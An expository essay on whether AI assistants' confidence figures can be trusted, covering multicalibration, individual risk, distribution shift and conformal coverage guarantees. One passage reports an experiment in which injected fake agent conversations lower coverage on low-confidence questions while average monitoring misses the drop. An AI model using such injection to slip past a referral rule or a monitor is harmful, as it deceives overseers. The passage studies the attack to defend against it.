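Named groups often overlap, as doses and rare diseases do. Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, requires a single set of reported figures to be right on average in every group on a list. In Roth and Tolbert's version, the condition is

| E[ f | S ] − E[ y | S ] | ≤ ε, for every group S on the list,

where f is the reported confidence, y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and ε is the tolerance. The list can include groups defined by the reports themselves, such as all answers marked "90% sure", so the condition can include ordinary calibration.

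To make average confidence match accuracy in every group, a developer finds a group where the two differ, shifts every confidence report in it by the difference, and repeats until no such group is left. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2023) shows that if a group makes up a share μ of all cases and its reports are off by Δ on average, the shift lowers the Brier score by exactly μΔ². The score cannot fall below zero, so the process has to end.

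The developer could start by lowering all of the assistant's medical reports from 90% to 85%. Rare-disease reports are then 25 points too high and dose reports about 10 points too low. Applying both corrections to the answer about a dose for a rare disease puts it at about 70%, which is not the success rate of any class in the table.

Another developer might correct the odds instead of the percentages. The odds of a right answer are 85 to 15 for medical answers in general, 60 to 40 for rare diseases and 95 to 5 for doses. If each topic multiplies the medical odds by its own factor, an answer about a dose for a rare disease has odds of about 5 to 1, or an 83% chance of being right. Both versions match the four larger classes to within about a point, but they differ by 13 points on this answer. The two graded answers about doses for rare diseases are far too few to show which version is better.

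The amount of data needed for multicalibration grows with the logarithm of the number of groups, which only doubles when the number of groups is squared. The size of the rarest group matters more. To measure the accuracy of rare-disease answers to within 5 points, the developer needs about 370 of them. Since only one answer in 200 is about a rare disease, the developer would have to grade about 74,000 answers chosen at random. Collecting rare-disease questions deliberately would take much less work, but the developer has to realise beforehand that rare diseases matter.

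### Dawid on individual risk

In *On Individual Risk*, the statistician Philip Dawid (2017) asks whether an individual has a risk at all, apart from the risks of groups. He uses the example of Angelina Jolie, who wrote that her doctors put her risk of breast cancer at 87%. The figure apparently came from a genetics company, which reported risks of "up to 87%" by age 70 for people with a mutation in either of two genes. Dawid asks whether Jolie was right to treat this group figure as her own risk.

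Adding more of her characteristics would make the group more like her, but also smaller, until it contained only her. The group's rate might not settle down as it shrank. It also isn't always clear how to narrow the group. In another of Dawid's examples, a student called Karl is about to take a statistics exam. We could estimate his risk of failing from how often he fails other exams, or from how often other students fail statistics. Both comparisons can be legitimate, but the two rates will usually differ. Similarly, a user could judge this assistant's answer to a medical question by how often it is right about medicine, or by how often other assistants get the same question right.

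Dawid then works in the opposite direction, starting with a probability for each individual, from any source, and testing these probabilities against what happens in groups. Ordinary calibration is too weak a test, because a forecaster who always says 50% passes it even if it rains exactly every second day. Dawid therefore requires calibration on every subset that someone could select using the forecaster's information, much as von Mises required a frequency to stay the same under every place selection. He proved that if two forecasters use the same information and both pass this test, the difference between their forecasts approaches zero as the sequence continues.

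This comes close to giving each individual a definite probability, but only in the limit. Changing any finite number of forecasts does not affect calibration over an infinite sequence, so the "90%" on the dose answer could become 10% and the system would still pass. The probabilities also depend on the information used, so a doctor who has seen the patient's blood tests may have a different but equally valid figure. Dawid concludes that there are no objective individual risks for forecasts to estimate. He still thinks that a good record in suitable groups justifies limited confidence in a forecaster's next figure. He also suggests basing forecasts on only a few characteristics, which makes them easier to validate but less specific to the person.

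### Two models that disagree

Dawid's theorem requires infinitely many cases. Roth and colleagues proved a version for finite data. It shows that two people who agree on the data, or on how to sample it, cannot keep disagreeing about many cases.

Suppose two models give probabilities that differ by more than ε on a share α of cases. If we split these cases by which model gives the higher probability, at least one of the two groups contains half of them or more. In that group the models' average predictions differ by more than ε, so at least one average must differ from the true rate by more than ε/2. The group is large enough to measure that rate, so the data show which model is wrong there. Shifting that model's predictions lowers its Brier score by at least αε²/8, or half as much if the shift is rounded, as it is in the paper's algorithm. The process therefore ends after a limited number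 of corrections, with two models that are at least as accurate as before and differ by more than ε on less than a share α of cases.

*Reconciling Heterogeneous Effects in Causal Inference* (Chang, Diana and Tolbert, 2024) describes a comparison of three established scores for heart disease risk. For at least 60% of the patients who might receive aspirin, the recommendation depended on which score the doctor used. Chang and colleagues propose reconciling models that disagree and call this a solution to the reference class problem. That claim is too strong for a single patient, and Tolbert and Roth state explicitly in a later paper that the problem remains for individuals.

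Guaranteeing this result also takes more data than it first appears. In Roth and Tolbert's example, 34,000 data points are enough, with 95% confidence, to make two fairly accurate models agree to within 5 points on 95% of cases. But that calculation leaves out constant factors, and the explicit bound that Roth and colleagues proved in 2023 would require about a billion data points, even for agreement on only 90% of cases. As with many such bounds, the number needed in practice is probably far lower.

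Even with unlimited data, models can agree and still be wrong. Roth and colleagues compare a world in which every day has a 50% chance of rain with one in which God chose the rainy days at random before the start of time. No record of the weather could distinguish the two, so forecasters who agree on 50% may be living in the second world. Roth and colleagues also consider Kasey, one of the 1% of people on whom two reconciled models still disagree. They can't tell Kasey which model is right, but they argue that few people are in this position, so an institution can refer such cases to experts or use whichever prediction is more favourable to the person.

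The user with the dose question is in Kasey's position. The versions of the assistant that report 70% and 83% disagree about answers that make up 0.02% of the record, so the theorem allows the disagreement to continue. Such cases are rare only in the population that supplied the data. Roth and colleagues note that if the sample misrepresents the real population, the models may disagree about many people. At a clinic for rare diseases, most dose questions might be of this kind.

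### Probabilities as model predictions

Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, argues that the reference class problem "is not actually a problem". On this view, every probability is the output of a prediction method, which uses some features of a situation to calculate a number and ignores the rest. A weather service, for example, uses temperature and pressure but not the state of the economy. Different methods give different probabilities for the same event, and none of them is the true one. Jolie could therefore call 87% her risk, as long as she understood that it depended on a model.

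Höltgen considers a method useful when it is calibrated on the cases that matter to someone's decisions. Here calibration means only that the predictions for a given finite set of events add up to the number of those events that occur. Suppose carrying an umbrella on a dry day causes 1 unit of inconvenience, and getting wet without one causes 3. Someone who wants the least expected inconvenience should take the umbrella when the chance of rain is above 25%. If the forecasts are calibrated at each level the forecaster uses, this threshold also gives the lowest actual total inconvenience of any threshold. The theorem behind this result covers a finite number of days and doesn't require any day to have a true probability of rain. So people should choose a method that seems likely to be calibrated on the cases they care about, rather than look for the right reference class.

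A frequentist guarantee works well for an organisation that makes many similar decisions. Suppose a hospital can have a pharmacist check the assistant's answers about doses, and acting on a wrong answer costs five times as much as a check. The hospital should skip the check only when an answer has more than an 80% chance of being right. It can grade a sample of these answers, choose a method of assigning confidence that is calibrated on them, and predict its total costs. Dose answers are a sensible reference class for the hospital because its costs depend on how many of them are wrong.

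A single user has no such total. With the same costs, the user would act on the answer if given the version that reports 83%, and check it if given the version that reports 70%. To be calibrated on one answer, the assistant would have to report 100% if the answer is right and 0% if it is wrong. Höltgen concedes that calibration is too much to hope for when someone makes only a few very serious decisions, such as choosing a treatment for breast cancer, and suggests more caution in such cases. He adds that good past calibration still gives some reason to trust a single prediction.

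That reason can be very weak. Höltgen proves that when d predictions are drawn from a larger population, the average error of the sample exceeds that of the population by ε or more in less than a fraction exp(−dε²/2) of the possible samples. For 500 predictions and an excess of 15 percentage points, the bound is 0.4%. For one prediction and an excess of 50 points, it is 88%, which rules out almost nothing. The bound also assumes that the new case comes from the same population, so someone still has to choose that population. Höltgen's view answers Hájek's metaphysical question and gives institutions a sensible way to handle the epistemological one, but a user with a single AI answer still faces much the same choice as before.

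Sometimes the choice doesn't affect what the user should do. If a wrong dose would be 25 times as bad for the user as having to call a pharmacist, the user should act on the answer without calling only if its chance of being right is above 96%. The success rates of the four larger classes and the reports of both corrected versions are all below 96%, so the user should call.

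## How deployment differs from the test

The sceptic's third premise is that deployment does not repeat the test population. A deployment usually repeats some features of the test and changes others. People may ask about subjects that the test left out, or the company may run the same model with different settings. Other AI agents may join the conversation, and the model's answers may change how people behave. Some of these differences invalidate a guarantee and others hardly affect it.

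### Unfamiliar subjects

Ovadia and colleagues (2019) tested how well existing methods for estimating a model's confidence work on data unlike its training data. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, used such tests to study what models learn when trained to predict their own accuracy. They trained ten small open-weight models on multiple-choice questions in science, medicine or arithmetic, then tested them on questions from different topics. Each model had to estimate its chance of success before it answered. Training raised the correlation between the models' stated confidence and their accuracy from 0.04 to 0.73.

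Yax and colleagues then compared the trained estimates with two quantities. A model's accuracy on a question is the probability it gives to the right option. Its consistency measures how strongly it favours any one option, right or wrong:

consistency = 1 − H / ln M,

where M is the number of options and H = −Σ p ln p is the entropy of the probabilities p that the model gives them. Consistency is 0 if all options are equally probable and 1 if the model always picks the same one. Suppose a model gives one wrong option 97% and each of the other three 1%. Its consistency is 0.88, but its accuracy is 0.01.

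On arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions, the confidence of the model Qwen3.5-9B correlated 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. On medicine, where the test covered new subjects, the correlations were 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency. When Yax and colleagues gave science and medical questions to the models they had trained on arithmetic, confidence also followed consistency. In general, the less a question resembled the training data, the closer confidence was to consistency.

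This is a problem when a model makes the same mistake every time. On the medical questions, Qwen3.5-9B's estimate of its chance of success never fell below 25%, the rate for blind guessing, although its real chance was close to zero on many questions. Meyer and colleagues found similar errors on trivia questions. They generated three more answers to each question, and all three agreed with the original answer in four of one model's nine mistakes and two of the other model's eight.

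Consistency is still useful on unfamiliar subjects, since its correlation with accuracy is high, at 0.81. The experiment covered only small models that answered without reasoning first. The figures from before and after training are not strictly comparable, because the earlier ones come from the models' written statements and the later ones from an added component that reads their internal state.

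*CALIBER* reports calibration errors after a change of subject. Unlike correlations, these errors show whether answers marked "90% sure" are right about 90% of the time. The researchers trained two models, with 7 billion and 30 billion parameters, to report confidence on mathematics problems, then tested them on GPQA (graduate-level science), TriviaQA (trivia) and SimpleQA (short factual questions that the models usually got wrong).

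| Questions | Smaller model: right | Smaller model: ECE | Larger model: right | Larger model: ECE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | 78.0% | 0.028 | 81.7% | 0.022 |
| GPQA | 38.2% | 0.093 | 58.0% | 0.025 |
| TriviaQA | 63.0% | 0.082 | 57.0% | 0.111 |
| SimpleQA | 5.0% | 0.296 | 4.9% | 0.399 |

The larger model's accuracy was almost 24 points lower on GPQA than on mathematics, but its calibration error barely changed, so its confidence must have fallen by nearly as much. This is the clearest case of calibration carrying over, although GPQA has only 198 questions and the smaller model's error more than tripled. Calibration mostly failed to carry over to SimpleQA, where the larger model got one question in twenty right but its average confidence may have been as high as 45%. The training still helped, because a version rewarded only for right answers had a calibration error of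 0.942.

A rival training method in the same experiment produced real models much like the assistant that always says "90% sure". On mathematics, the larger model trained this way had an ECE of 0.023, close to the 0.022 in the table. But its AUROC was 0.508, so its confidence hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Its ECE was 0.190 on GPQA, 0.183 on TriviaQA and 0.756 on SimpleQA. A model that had the same accuracy on each set and always said 80.5% would have matched all four ECEs to within 0.001.

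A tester could have noticed the low AUROC before release, but a high AUROC doesn't ensure that a method will stay calibrated on other questions. A third method had a slightly higher AUROC on mathematics than *CALIBER*'s, 0.807 against 0.797, and a similar ECE of 0.029, but its ECE on GPQA was 0.130.

*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* shows roughly how much calibration can worsen under a more modest change of questions. Its method learns from whether two answers to the same question agree, so it needs no graded answers. When the calibration and test questions came from the same set, the average calibration error was 0.046 for mathematics and 0.119 for general questions. When the researchers calibrated on one set and tested on another of the same type, the errors rose to 0.095 and 0.157. The earlier test across groups of languages gave an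 error of 0.08.

A simpler version of the method adjusts the model's output probabilities. It worked well within one set of mathematics problems, with an error of 0.045. When carried over from one set to another, its error was 0.140, worse than the 0.101 from leaving the probabilities unadjusted. A correction that helps in one population can therefore do harm in another, even when both consist of mathematics problems.

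### The same model with different settings

A company can also change how it runs a model. Two common settings are temperature and numerical precision. Temperature is the number by which software divides the model's internal scores before turning them into probabilities. Companies reduce numerical precision to save memory.

Suppose a developer calibrates a model at a temperature of 2, and the resulting rule keeps every option with a probability of at least 10%. If the model gives four options 60%, 20%, 12% and 8% at that temperature, the prediction set contains the first three. At a temperature of 0.5, the same model gives them about 98.6%, 1.2%, 0.2% and 0.03%, so the set contains only the first option and no longer covers the right answer if that is the second. The model's first choice is the same at both temperatures, so a developer checking its accuracy would see no change.

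In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) measured this effect in eight small language models with a coverage target of 90%. They used four tasks with fixed lists of answers: MMLU-Pro (exam-style questions), CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning), DBpedia-14 (sorting texts into 14 classes) and MobileActions (choosing actions on a phone). They combined four temperatures with three levels of precision to get twelve settings. They kept the deployment setting at the lowest precision and a temperature of 0.5, and calibrated at each of the twelve settings in turn.

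| Task | Calibrated at the setting in use | Calibrated at another setting, average | Calibrated at another setting, worst |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.902 | 0.639 | 0.508 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.912 | 0.827 | 0.789 |
| DBpedia-14 | 0.901 | 0.863 | 0.827 |

These are averages over the eight models. On MobileActions, average coverage stayed within a few points of the target.

On MMLU-Pro, prediction sets that should have missed the right answer one time in ten missed it more than one time in three, although the model and the source of the questions were the same. This is a concept shift, because the chance that the set contains the right answer to the same question has changed.

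The 0.639 comes from an unfavourable case, because low temperatures were the most sensitive to a mismatch. When Doula and Mühlhäuser averaged over all four temperatures in use, coverage on MMLU-Pro was 0.842 after an average mismatch and 0.719 after the worst. Some mismatches raised coverage. In the example above, a developer who calibrated at 0.5 and ran the model at 2 would probably get sets that are too large.

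Different settings are the easiest difference between test and deployment to avoid, because the company chooses them. It can test with the settings it will use and recalibrate when it changes them. An outside tester may not know what the settings are or when they change.

### Other agents in the conversation

In some systems, several AI agents read one another's answers before they settle on one. Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, calibrated four open models on multiple-choice questions that each model answered alone, again with a target of 90%. They then showed each model the same questions with an invented conversation in which other agents gave their answers.

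Coverage fell to 74% when all the other agents gave the same wrong answer, and rose to about 94% when they disagreed or all gave the right answer. To explain the fall, Hu and Su suppose that the calibrated rule keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.42. On its own, the model gives the right option a probability of 0.55, so the set includes it. After reading the conversation, the model gives the right option 0.25 and the wrong option the other agents chose 0.70, so the set contains only the wrong answer.

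Coverage fell most on questions where the model had been unsure. Hu and Su combined the four models into one system and looked at the tenth of questions where its confidence in the right answer had been just high enough for that answer to be covered. Coverage of these questions fell from 87% to 47%, while overall coverage was 76%.

An attacker who can insert messages does not need to know the right answers to exploit this. When Hu and Su targeted only the 10% of questions on which the system reported the least confidence, coverage of those questions fell from 92% to 52%. Overall coverage fell only from 90% to 86%, so a company that watched the average could easily miss the attack. A marginal guarantee does not ensure 90% coverage for these questions in particular, although they had it before the attack.

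Hu and Su also tested a safety rule under which the system acts alone if its prediction set contains one answer and otherwise refers the question to a person. Among questions where the false conversation had changed the system's first choice from right to wrong, the set contained only the wrong answer 12% of the time, so the system would have acted on it. For the largest model they tested, Qwen2.5-32B, the figure was 71%.

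The drop in coverage varied by model. When each model was calibrated separately, Qwen2.5-7B's coverage fell to 61% while Gemma-2-9B's stayed at 90%, although Gemma-2-9B's coverage of questions just above its cutoff fell to 71%. Calibrating the combined system on conversations where the agents all agreed on a wrong answer restored its coverage to 90%, but its sets became so large that it acted alone on only 3.6% of questions, down from 44.6%.

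The experiment shows how badly coverage can fail, but not how often it fails in real use, because the researchers wrote the conversations. In real use, how often several agents agree on a wrong answer depends on how independent their mistakes are. Agents that run on the same model will probably share many mistakes, so unanimous errors could occur without an attacker.

### Predictions that change the outcome

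The bank in *Performative Prediction*, by Perdomo and colleagues, makes defaults more likely by charging more to borrowers with a high forecast risk. Invented numbers show where this can lead. Suppose 15% of a group of borrowers default at the ordinary interest rate. The bank starts to set rates by forecast, and every percentage point of forecast risk adds a quarter of a point to the default rate:

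default rate = 15% + forecast / 4.

The bank's first forecast is 15%, which is perfectly calibrated on its past loans. But the higher interest pushes the default rate to 18.75%. If the bank retrains its model and forecasts 18.75%, defaults rise to 19.7%. With further retraining, the forecast and the default rate both approach 20%.

A forecast of 20% is calibrated on the outcomes it helps to produce, which Perdomo and colleagues call performative stability. This is a repeated-sampling property in a fairly ordinary sense, since the bank could lend to one such group after another and see 20% default each time. But a quarter of those defaults would not have happened without the forecast, so calibration doesn't show that the forecast did no harm.

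Retraining converges here because borrowers react only mildly to the forecast. If each point of forecast risk added more than a point to the default rate, every round of retraining would leave the forecast further below the actual default rate, until nearly everyone defaulted. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the population responds only slightly to small changes in the model and the measure of error meets certain mathematical conditions. They also show that it can fail to converge if any of these assumptions is false.

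The theory lets the population depend on the model, but it still assumes a form of repetition in which releasing the same model at two different times produces the same population. This seems doubtful for a chatbot, because people's habits and the world around them change even when the model doesn't.

People respond when AI companies release new abilities. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that after a new image generator came out in April 2026, the share of ChatGPT messages about images and other media rose to 7.8%. These usage figures don't show whether seeing "90% sure" leads people to ask harder questions, as in the running example.

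### How fast real use changes

Anthropic (2026) found that coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations with its chatbot, Claude, between November 2025 and February 2026, while personal use rose from 35% to 42%. School holidays and an influx of casual users each explain part of the change.

When the mix of questions changes, overall accuracy changes by the share of questions that moves times the difference in accuracy. If the assistant in the running example got 95% of coursework questions right, as with its easy questions, and 70% of personal questions right, as with its hard ones, the change over those three months would lower its accuracy by 0.07 × 25, or 1.75 percentage points. That is less than the 7.5 points it lost when 30% of its questions moved from easy to hard. The real questions may not have become harder at all, since the education needed to understand people's prompts to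 Claude fell slightly, from 12.2 to 11.9 years.

Anthropic also found that almost all the tasks in the February sample had appeared in earlier ones. The sceptic's third premise is therefore too strong if it means that the population is new each month. A developer who samples real conversations in November gets a fairly good picture of the topics in February. Benchmarks may not give such a picture, because their questions often do not come from real use.

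However, use doesn't drift steadily in one direction. Anthropic (2026) reported in January that the ten most common tasks had risen slightly to 24% of Claude conversations in November, but by February they had fallen to 19%. Changes can also add up. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* reports that requests for information grew from 14% to 24% of messages, while writing tasks fell from 36% to 24%.

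Users also change. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* reports that six months after signing up, people sent 50% more messages a day and had tried twice as many kinds of task. On Claude, people who had signed up at least six months earlier had successful conversations about 3 percentage points more often than newer users with the same kind of task. If they had learned to ask better questions, this is a gradual, favourable concept shift. But Claude judged which conversations were successful, and people who had little success may have stopped using it.

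Some changes are much faster. In another report, Anthropic (2026) found that personal use rises from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. With the accuracies assumed above, the assistant's overall accuracy would fall by almost 4 points every Saturday and recover on Monday. This pattern repeats, so a test that covers whole weeks can allow for it.

Tax questions were eight times as common on 14 April, just before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May, and dropped sharply on 16 April. A developer who sampled conversations in May would see few of them. If a new tax law had made the assistant's knowledge outdated, most of the resulting errors would come within a few days, probably before anyone had graded enough answers to notice.

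A new model can change accuracy on every kind of question at once. Anthropic's February sample coincided with the release of Claude Opus 4.6, which replaced Opus 4.5 as the company's most capable model after three months. Coursework's share fell by 7 points over the same period. Companies know when they release a model or change its settings, so they can test again first, but they get no such warning of a false conversation between agents.

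The published reports give topic counts but not accuracy on each topic or the systems' reported confidence. The 25-point difference in accuracy used above is therefore an assumption. If the real difference were 50 points, the estimated losses would double, and if it were zero, the changes in topic would not matter.

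## Guarantees that assume how the population changes

A developer who knows something about how use will differ from the test can still offer a guarantee, and its strength depends on what the developer knows. In the running example, a developer who knows that half the questions will be hard can calculate in advance that the assistant will be 82.5% accurate in use. One who knows only a limit on the change can guarantee 75% or 60% accuracy, depending on the kind of limit. A developer who knows no limit may still learn something from a series of earlier deployments.

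### A known change in the mix

Importance weighting corrects old test results for a known change in the mix. Each result counts in proportion to

w(x) = q(x)/p(x),

where p(x) is the share of questions of kind x in the test and q(x) is their share in use.

| | Easy questions | Hard questions | All questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share in the test | 80% | 20% | |
| Share in use | 50% | 50% | |
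| Weight | 0.625 | 2.5 | |
| Right answers, weighted | 760 × 0.625 = 475 | 140 × 2.5 = 350 | 825 |
| All answers, weighted | 800 × 0.625 = 500 | 200 × 2.5 = 500 | 1,000 |

The price is a less precise estimate, because half of the total weight now rests on only 200 answers. A common rule of thumb gives the effective sample size as

(Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²,

which here is 1,000²/1,562.5, or 640. The real loss is a little larger, because the hard questions also have the more variable outcomes. The standard error is about 1.7 percentage points, as it would be for roughly 520 questions from the new mix, and the 95% interval runs from about 79% to 86%. If hard questions had made up only 1% of the test, the 1,000 answers would have been worth about 40. If the test had contained none, no weight could have made up for it.

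Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, apply the same weights to conformal prediction. The ordinary method relies on the new case being equally likely to have any rank among the graded ones. When hard questions become more common, the new score is more likely to be a high one. Tibshirani and colleagues therefore give graded case i the share

w(Xᵢ) / ( w(X₁) + … + w(Xₙ) + w(x) )

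of the total weight, where x is the new question. The rest of the weight goes to an infinitely high score, which stands in for the unknown score of the new question. For 90% coverage, the cutoff is the lowest score at which the accumulated weight reaches 90%.

Suppose the developer has graded 79 easy and 20 hard questions, and the nine highest scores all belong to hard ones. Ordinary conformal prediction sets its cutoff at the 90th of the 99 scores, just below those nine. If the next question is easy, the weights add up to 79 × 0.625 + 20 × 2.5 + 0.625 = 100, so each hard question carries 2.5% of the total. The nine highest scores then carry 22.5%, more than twice the 10% that the target allows. The cutoff has to rise to the 96th score, which leaves 8.1% of the weight above it. The resulting prediction sets are larger and cover at least 90% of questions from the new mix.

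Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, which they split at random 5,000 times. Ordinary 90% intervals covered 90.2% of cases from the original mix, but only 82.2% after they resampled the data to change the mix. Weighting by the true ratio raised coverage to 90.8%. It also made coverage vary more between splits, about as much as for unweighted intervals built from a sample cut to the effective number of cases.

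A developer usually has to estimate the ratio. Tibshirani and colleagues did so by training a classifier to distinguish old cases from new ones, which requires a sample of new questions but no graded answers. If the two samples are equally large and the classifier gives a question an 80% chance of being new, questions like it are about four times as common as before, so its weight is 4. Average coverage with estimated weights was 91.0%. One of their two classifiers sometimes gave a case a 100% chance of being new, which implies an infinite weight, so they capped its estimates at 99%.

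Sometimes a summary of the new population is enough to calculate the weights. Tibshirani and colleagues imagine a hospital that wants predictions for its patients but will not reveal which of them have a sensitive trait. If patients with the same trait are otherwise alike there and at the hospital that supplied the original data, only the share of its patients with the trait is needed. Similarly, a company could disclose the share of each type of question its users ask, and an outside tester could use those shares to correct a published accuracy figure without seeing any conversations. The correction would be right only if questions within each type were similar in the test and in use.

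Like the ordinary method, weighted conformal prediction guarantees coverage only on average over calibration samples. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) studies how far coverage can be from the target when the cutoff comes from a single calibration sample. In one of its examples, a group of cases becomes 21 times as common and all others become about 1% rarer. A bound that depends only on the largest ratio is the same as if the calibration set were 21 times smaller. This is very pessimistic, because the group must have grown from only about 0.05% of cases to about 1%, and by the rule of thumb the loss is about a sixth of the sample.

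A developer with enough hard questions can avoid weights by calibrating the two types separately. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that a method with the right coverage for every kind of case also has the right coverage for any mix of them. But separate calibration needs plenty of graded answers of each kind, whereas weighting corrects only for one particular new mix.

### What ungraded questions cannot show

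Weighting by kind of question assumes that the assistant still gets 95% of easy questions and 70% of hard ones right. Angelopoulos and colleagues extend the method to any change in the population, but the weights then depend on how much more or less common each combination of question and right answer has become. They think estimating these weights is feasible mainly when only the mix of questions or only the mix of right answers has changed.

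Suppose there are two possible worlds, and half the questions are hard in each. In the first, nothing else has changed, and 82.5% of the assistant's answers are right. In the second, the new tax law from the earlier example has also lowered the assistant's accuracy to 87.5% on easy questions and 62.5% on hard ones, or 75% overall. The developer's logs are identical in both worlds because people ask the same questions and the assistant gives the same answers with the same "90% sure".

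A method that uses only the old test results and the new logs must give the same estimate in both worlds, so its estimate is wrong by at least 3.75 points in one of them. Collecting more logs would not help. The logs could look the same even in a third world where every answer has become wrong. In practice, the logs may contain hints, such as complaints or questions that mention the new law, but nobody can turn a hint into an accuracy figure without knowing the right answers. Grading about 500 answers from use would be enough to distinguish 82.5% accuracy from 75%, with a 2.5% risk of error either way.

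Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, measured how far coverage can fall when the link between inputs and right answers changes. They calibrated image classifiers on ordinary pictures to a target of 80% coverage, then altered the pictures' appearance and added noise. On handwritten digits, coverage fell to 72% under the mildest change they report and 24% under the strongest. They note that reweighting is not generally enough in this setting.

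Siahkali and colleagues had the classifier label the new pictures itself, with random labels wherever it was unsure. Coverage was then 90% under the mildest change but only 53% under the strongest. Recalibrating on correctly labelled new pictures gave about 80% in both cases. Under the strongest change, this required large prediction sets, which contained an average of 5.5 of the ten digits.

### A limit on the change

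Suppose the developer does not know the new mix but is sure that no kind of question will become more than B times as common. If the error rate e(x) on each kind stays the same, then

error in use = Σ q(x)e(x) ≤ B × Σ p(x)e(x) = B × error in the test.

With B = 2.5, an error rate of 10% can rise to at most 25%. The actual rate in the example is 17.5%. It would reach 25% if all the errors came from one kind of question that the assistant always got wrong, and that kind made up 10% of questions in the test but 25% in use.

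Another common measure of change is the total variation distance, the largest difference between an event's probabilities in two populations. It is 0.3 in the example, because the share of hard questions rises by 30 points. A wrong answer is an event, so if the distance is at most 0.3 when measured on questions together with their correct answers, the error rate can rise by at most 30 points, to 40%. This limit also holds under concept shift.

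| What the developer knows | Accuracy of "90% sure" answers | Allows for concept shift |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Half the questions will be hard | 82.5% | No |
| No kind becomes more than 2.5 times as common | At least 75% | No |
| The total variation distance is at most 0.3 | At least 60% | Yes |

A developer can also build the allowance into the prediction sets. If no kind of case becomes more than 2.5 times as common, calibrating for 4% errors keeps the error rate in use at or below 10%. Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Validation*, developed this approach for f-divergences, which are measures that compare the probabilities of each outcome in two populations. Total variation distance is one of these measures, and *When Environments Shift* (2026) gives its worst-case coverage as the original coverage minus the distance. If the distance is at most 0.05, calibrating at 95%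 guarantees 90% coverage in use. If it could be 0.1 or more, only a set containing every possible answer guarantees 90%.

These worst-case methods don't distinguish a change in the questions from a change in the right answers. *Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) treats the two separately, which can give smaller prediction sets. For example, a developer could reweight the test results to match the new mix of questions, which gives 82.5%, then subtract 5 points in case accuracy on each type of question has fallen by that much. The guaranteed accuracy would be 77.5%, even though the mix changed by far more than 5 points.

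Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, allow every past case to come from a different population. They prove that

loss of coverage ≤ Σ wᵢdᵢ / (1 + Σ wᵢ),

where wᵢ is a weight between 0 and 1 that the developer fixes in advance. The distance dᵢ compares the data in their actual order with the data after the new case and case i have swapped places. If swaps make no difference, as with exchangeable data, nothing is lost. For independent cases, dᵢ is at most 2d − d², where d is the distance between the populations behind case i and the new case. With d = 0.3 throughout, this gives 0.51, so the bound guarantees only about 39% coverage. The simpler argument gives 60%, but it requires all the graded cases to be independent draws from one population.

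The bound is more useful when the population drifts slowly and someone keeps grading recent answers. Suppose each new question moves the population by at most 0.0001, and the developer multiplies an answer's weight by 0.99 for each step into the past. The loss is then at most 2 × 0.0001/(1 − 0.99), or 2 percentage points. After a sudden change, the loss is at most 0.99ᵏ once k more answers have arrived, which is 37 points after 100 answers and 5 points after 300. Reducing the weights faster lets the method adapt sooner, but it leaves fewer effective cases and makes the prediction sets larger. On electricity data from Australia, the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction fell far below its 90% target over a long stretch, while the weighted version stayed close to it.

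### Who can vouch for the limit

All these guarantees depend on a limit on how far conditions can change, which the developer has to justify. Siahkali and colleagues treat theirs as known in advance, and consider this natural for sensors because physical constraints restrict the change. It is hard to think of a similar constraint on what people ask a chatbot.

Past usage can show that an assumed limit on how much the population changes is too low. The 7-point fall in coursework on Claude means that the total variation distance between November and February was at least 0.07, and the weekend rise in personal use implies a minimum of nearly 0.15. The true distances may be larger, because describing the questions in finer detail can increase the measured distance but never reduce it. If every detail of a question counts, the distance between two months may be close to 1, since people ask about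 events that had not happened by the earlier month. A limit on the change in the whole population is then likely to be either false or too loose to be useful.

Barber and colleagues show that only changes that affect the scores matter for coverage. Similarly, only changes in the rate of right answers matter for the assistant's accuracy. If the distance counts only those changes, it is just 0.075 in the example, and adding 7.5 points to the test error of 10% gives exactly 17.5%. But a developer needs graded answers from deployment to measure this distance, and could use them to measure the accuracy directly.

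The method of Cauchois and colleagues requires an estimate of the expected future shift. That estimate has to come from existing data, so it can only be as good as the assumption that future changes will resemble past ones. Barber and colleagues acknowledge that if the new case comes from a population that is nothing like the old one, no method, including theirs, can guarantee coverage without further assumptions.

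Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT-JEV*, draw the same conclusion about unseen shifts and report a track record instead. Their language models choose among fixed options and decline to answer when a risk score is too high. The researchers set the threshold aiming to keep the error rate at or below 10%, using the original tasks and two further datasets as examples of a shift. The error rate exceeded 10% in 3 to 5 of 27 tests on shifted data, compared with 9 to 14 for a rule based on conformal prediction sets. This is useful evidence, but the tests are not independent because they reuse the same environments with different training runs.

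### Certifying an error rate, or refusing

Even a correct limit may not be enough. In *Certify or Refuse*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) consider a company that wants its system to answer at least a stated share of questions, with at most a stated share of those answers wrong. The company has graded test questions and ungraded questions from deployment. A method must either certify that the system will meet both targets or refuse. They assume pure covariate shift and a known limit on how much more common any kind of question can become.

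They prove that no amount of data is enough in general when the company knows nothing about the weights except the limit. For any sample sizes, they construct a situation where a system comfortably meets its targets, but no valid method will certify it more than half the time. In the proof, the targets are to answer at least half the questions and get no more than half of those wrong, and a valid method issues a false certificate at most one time in eight.

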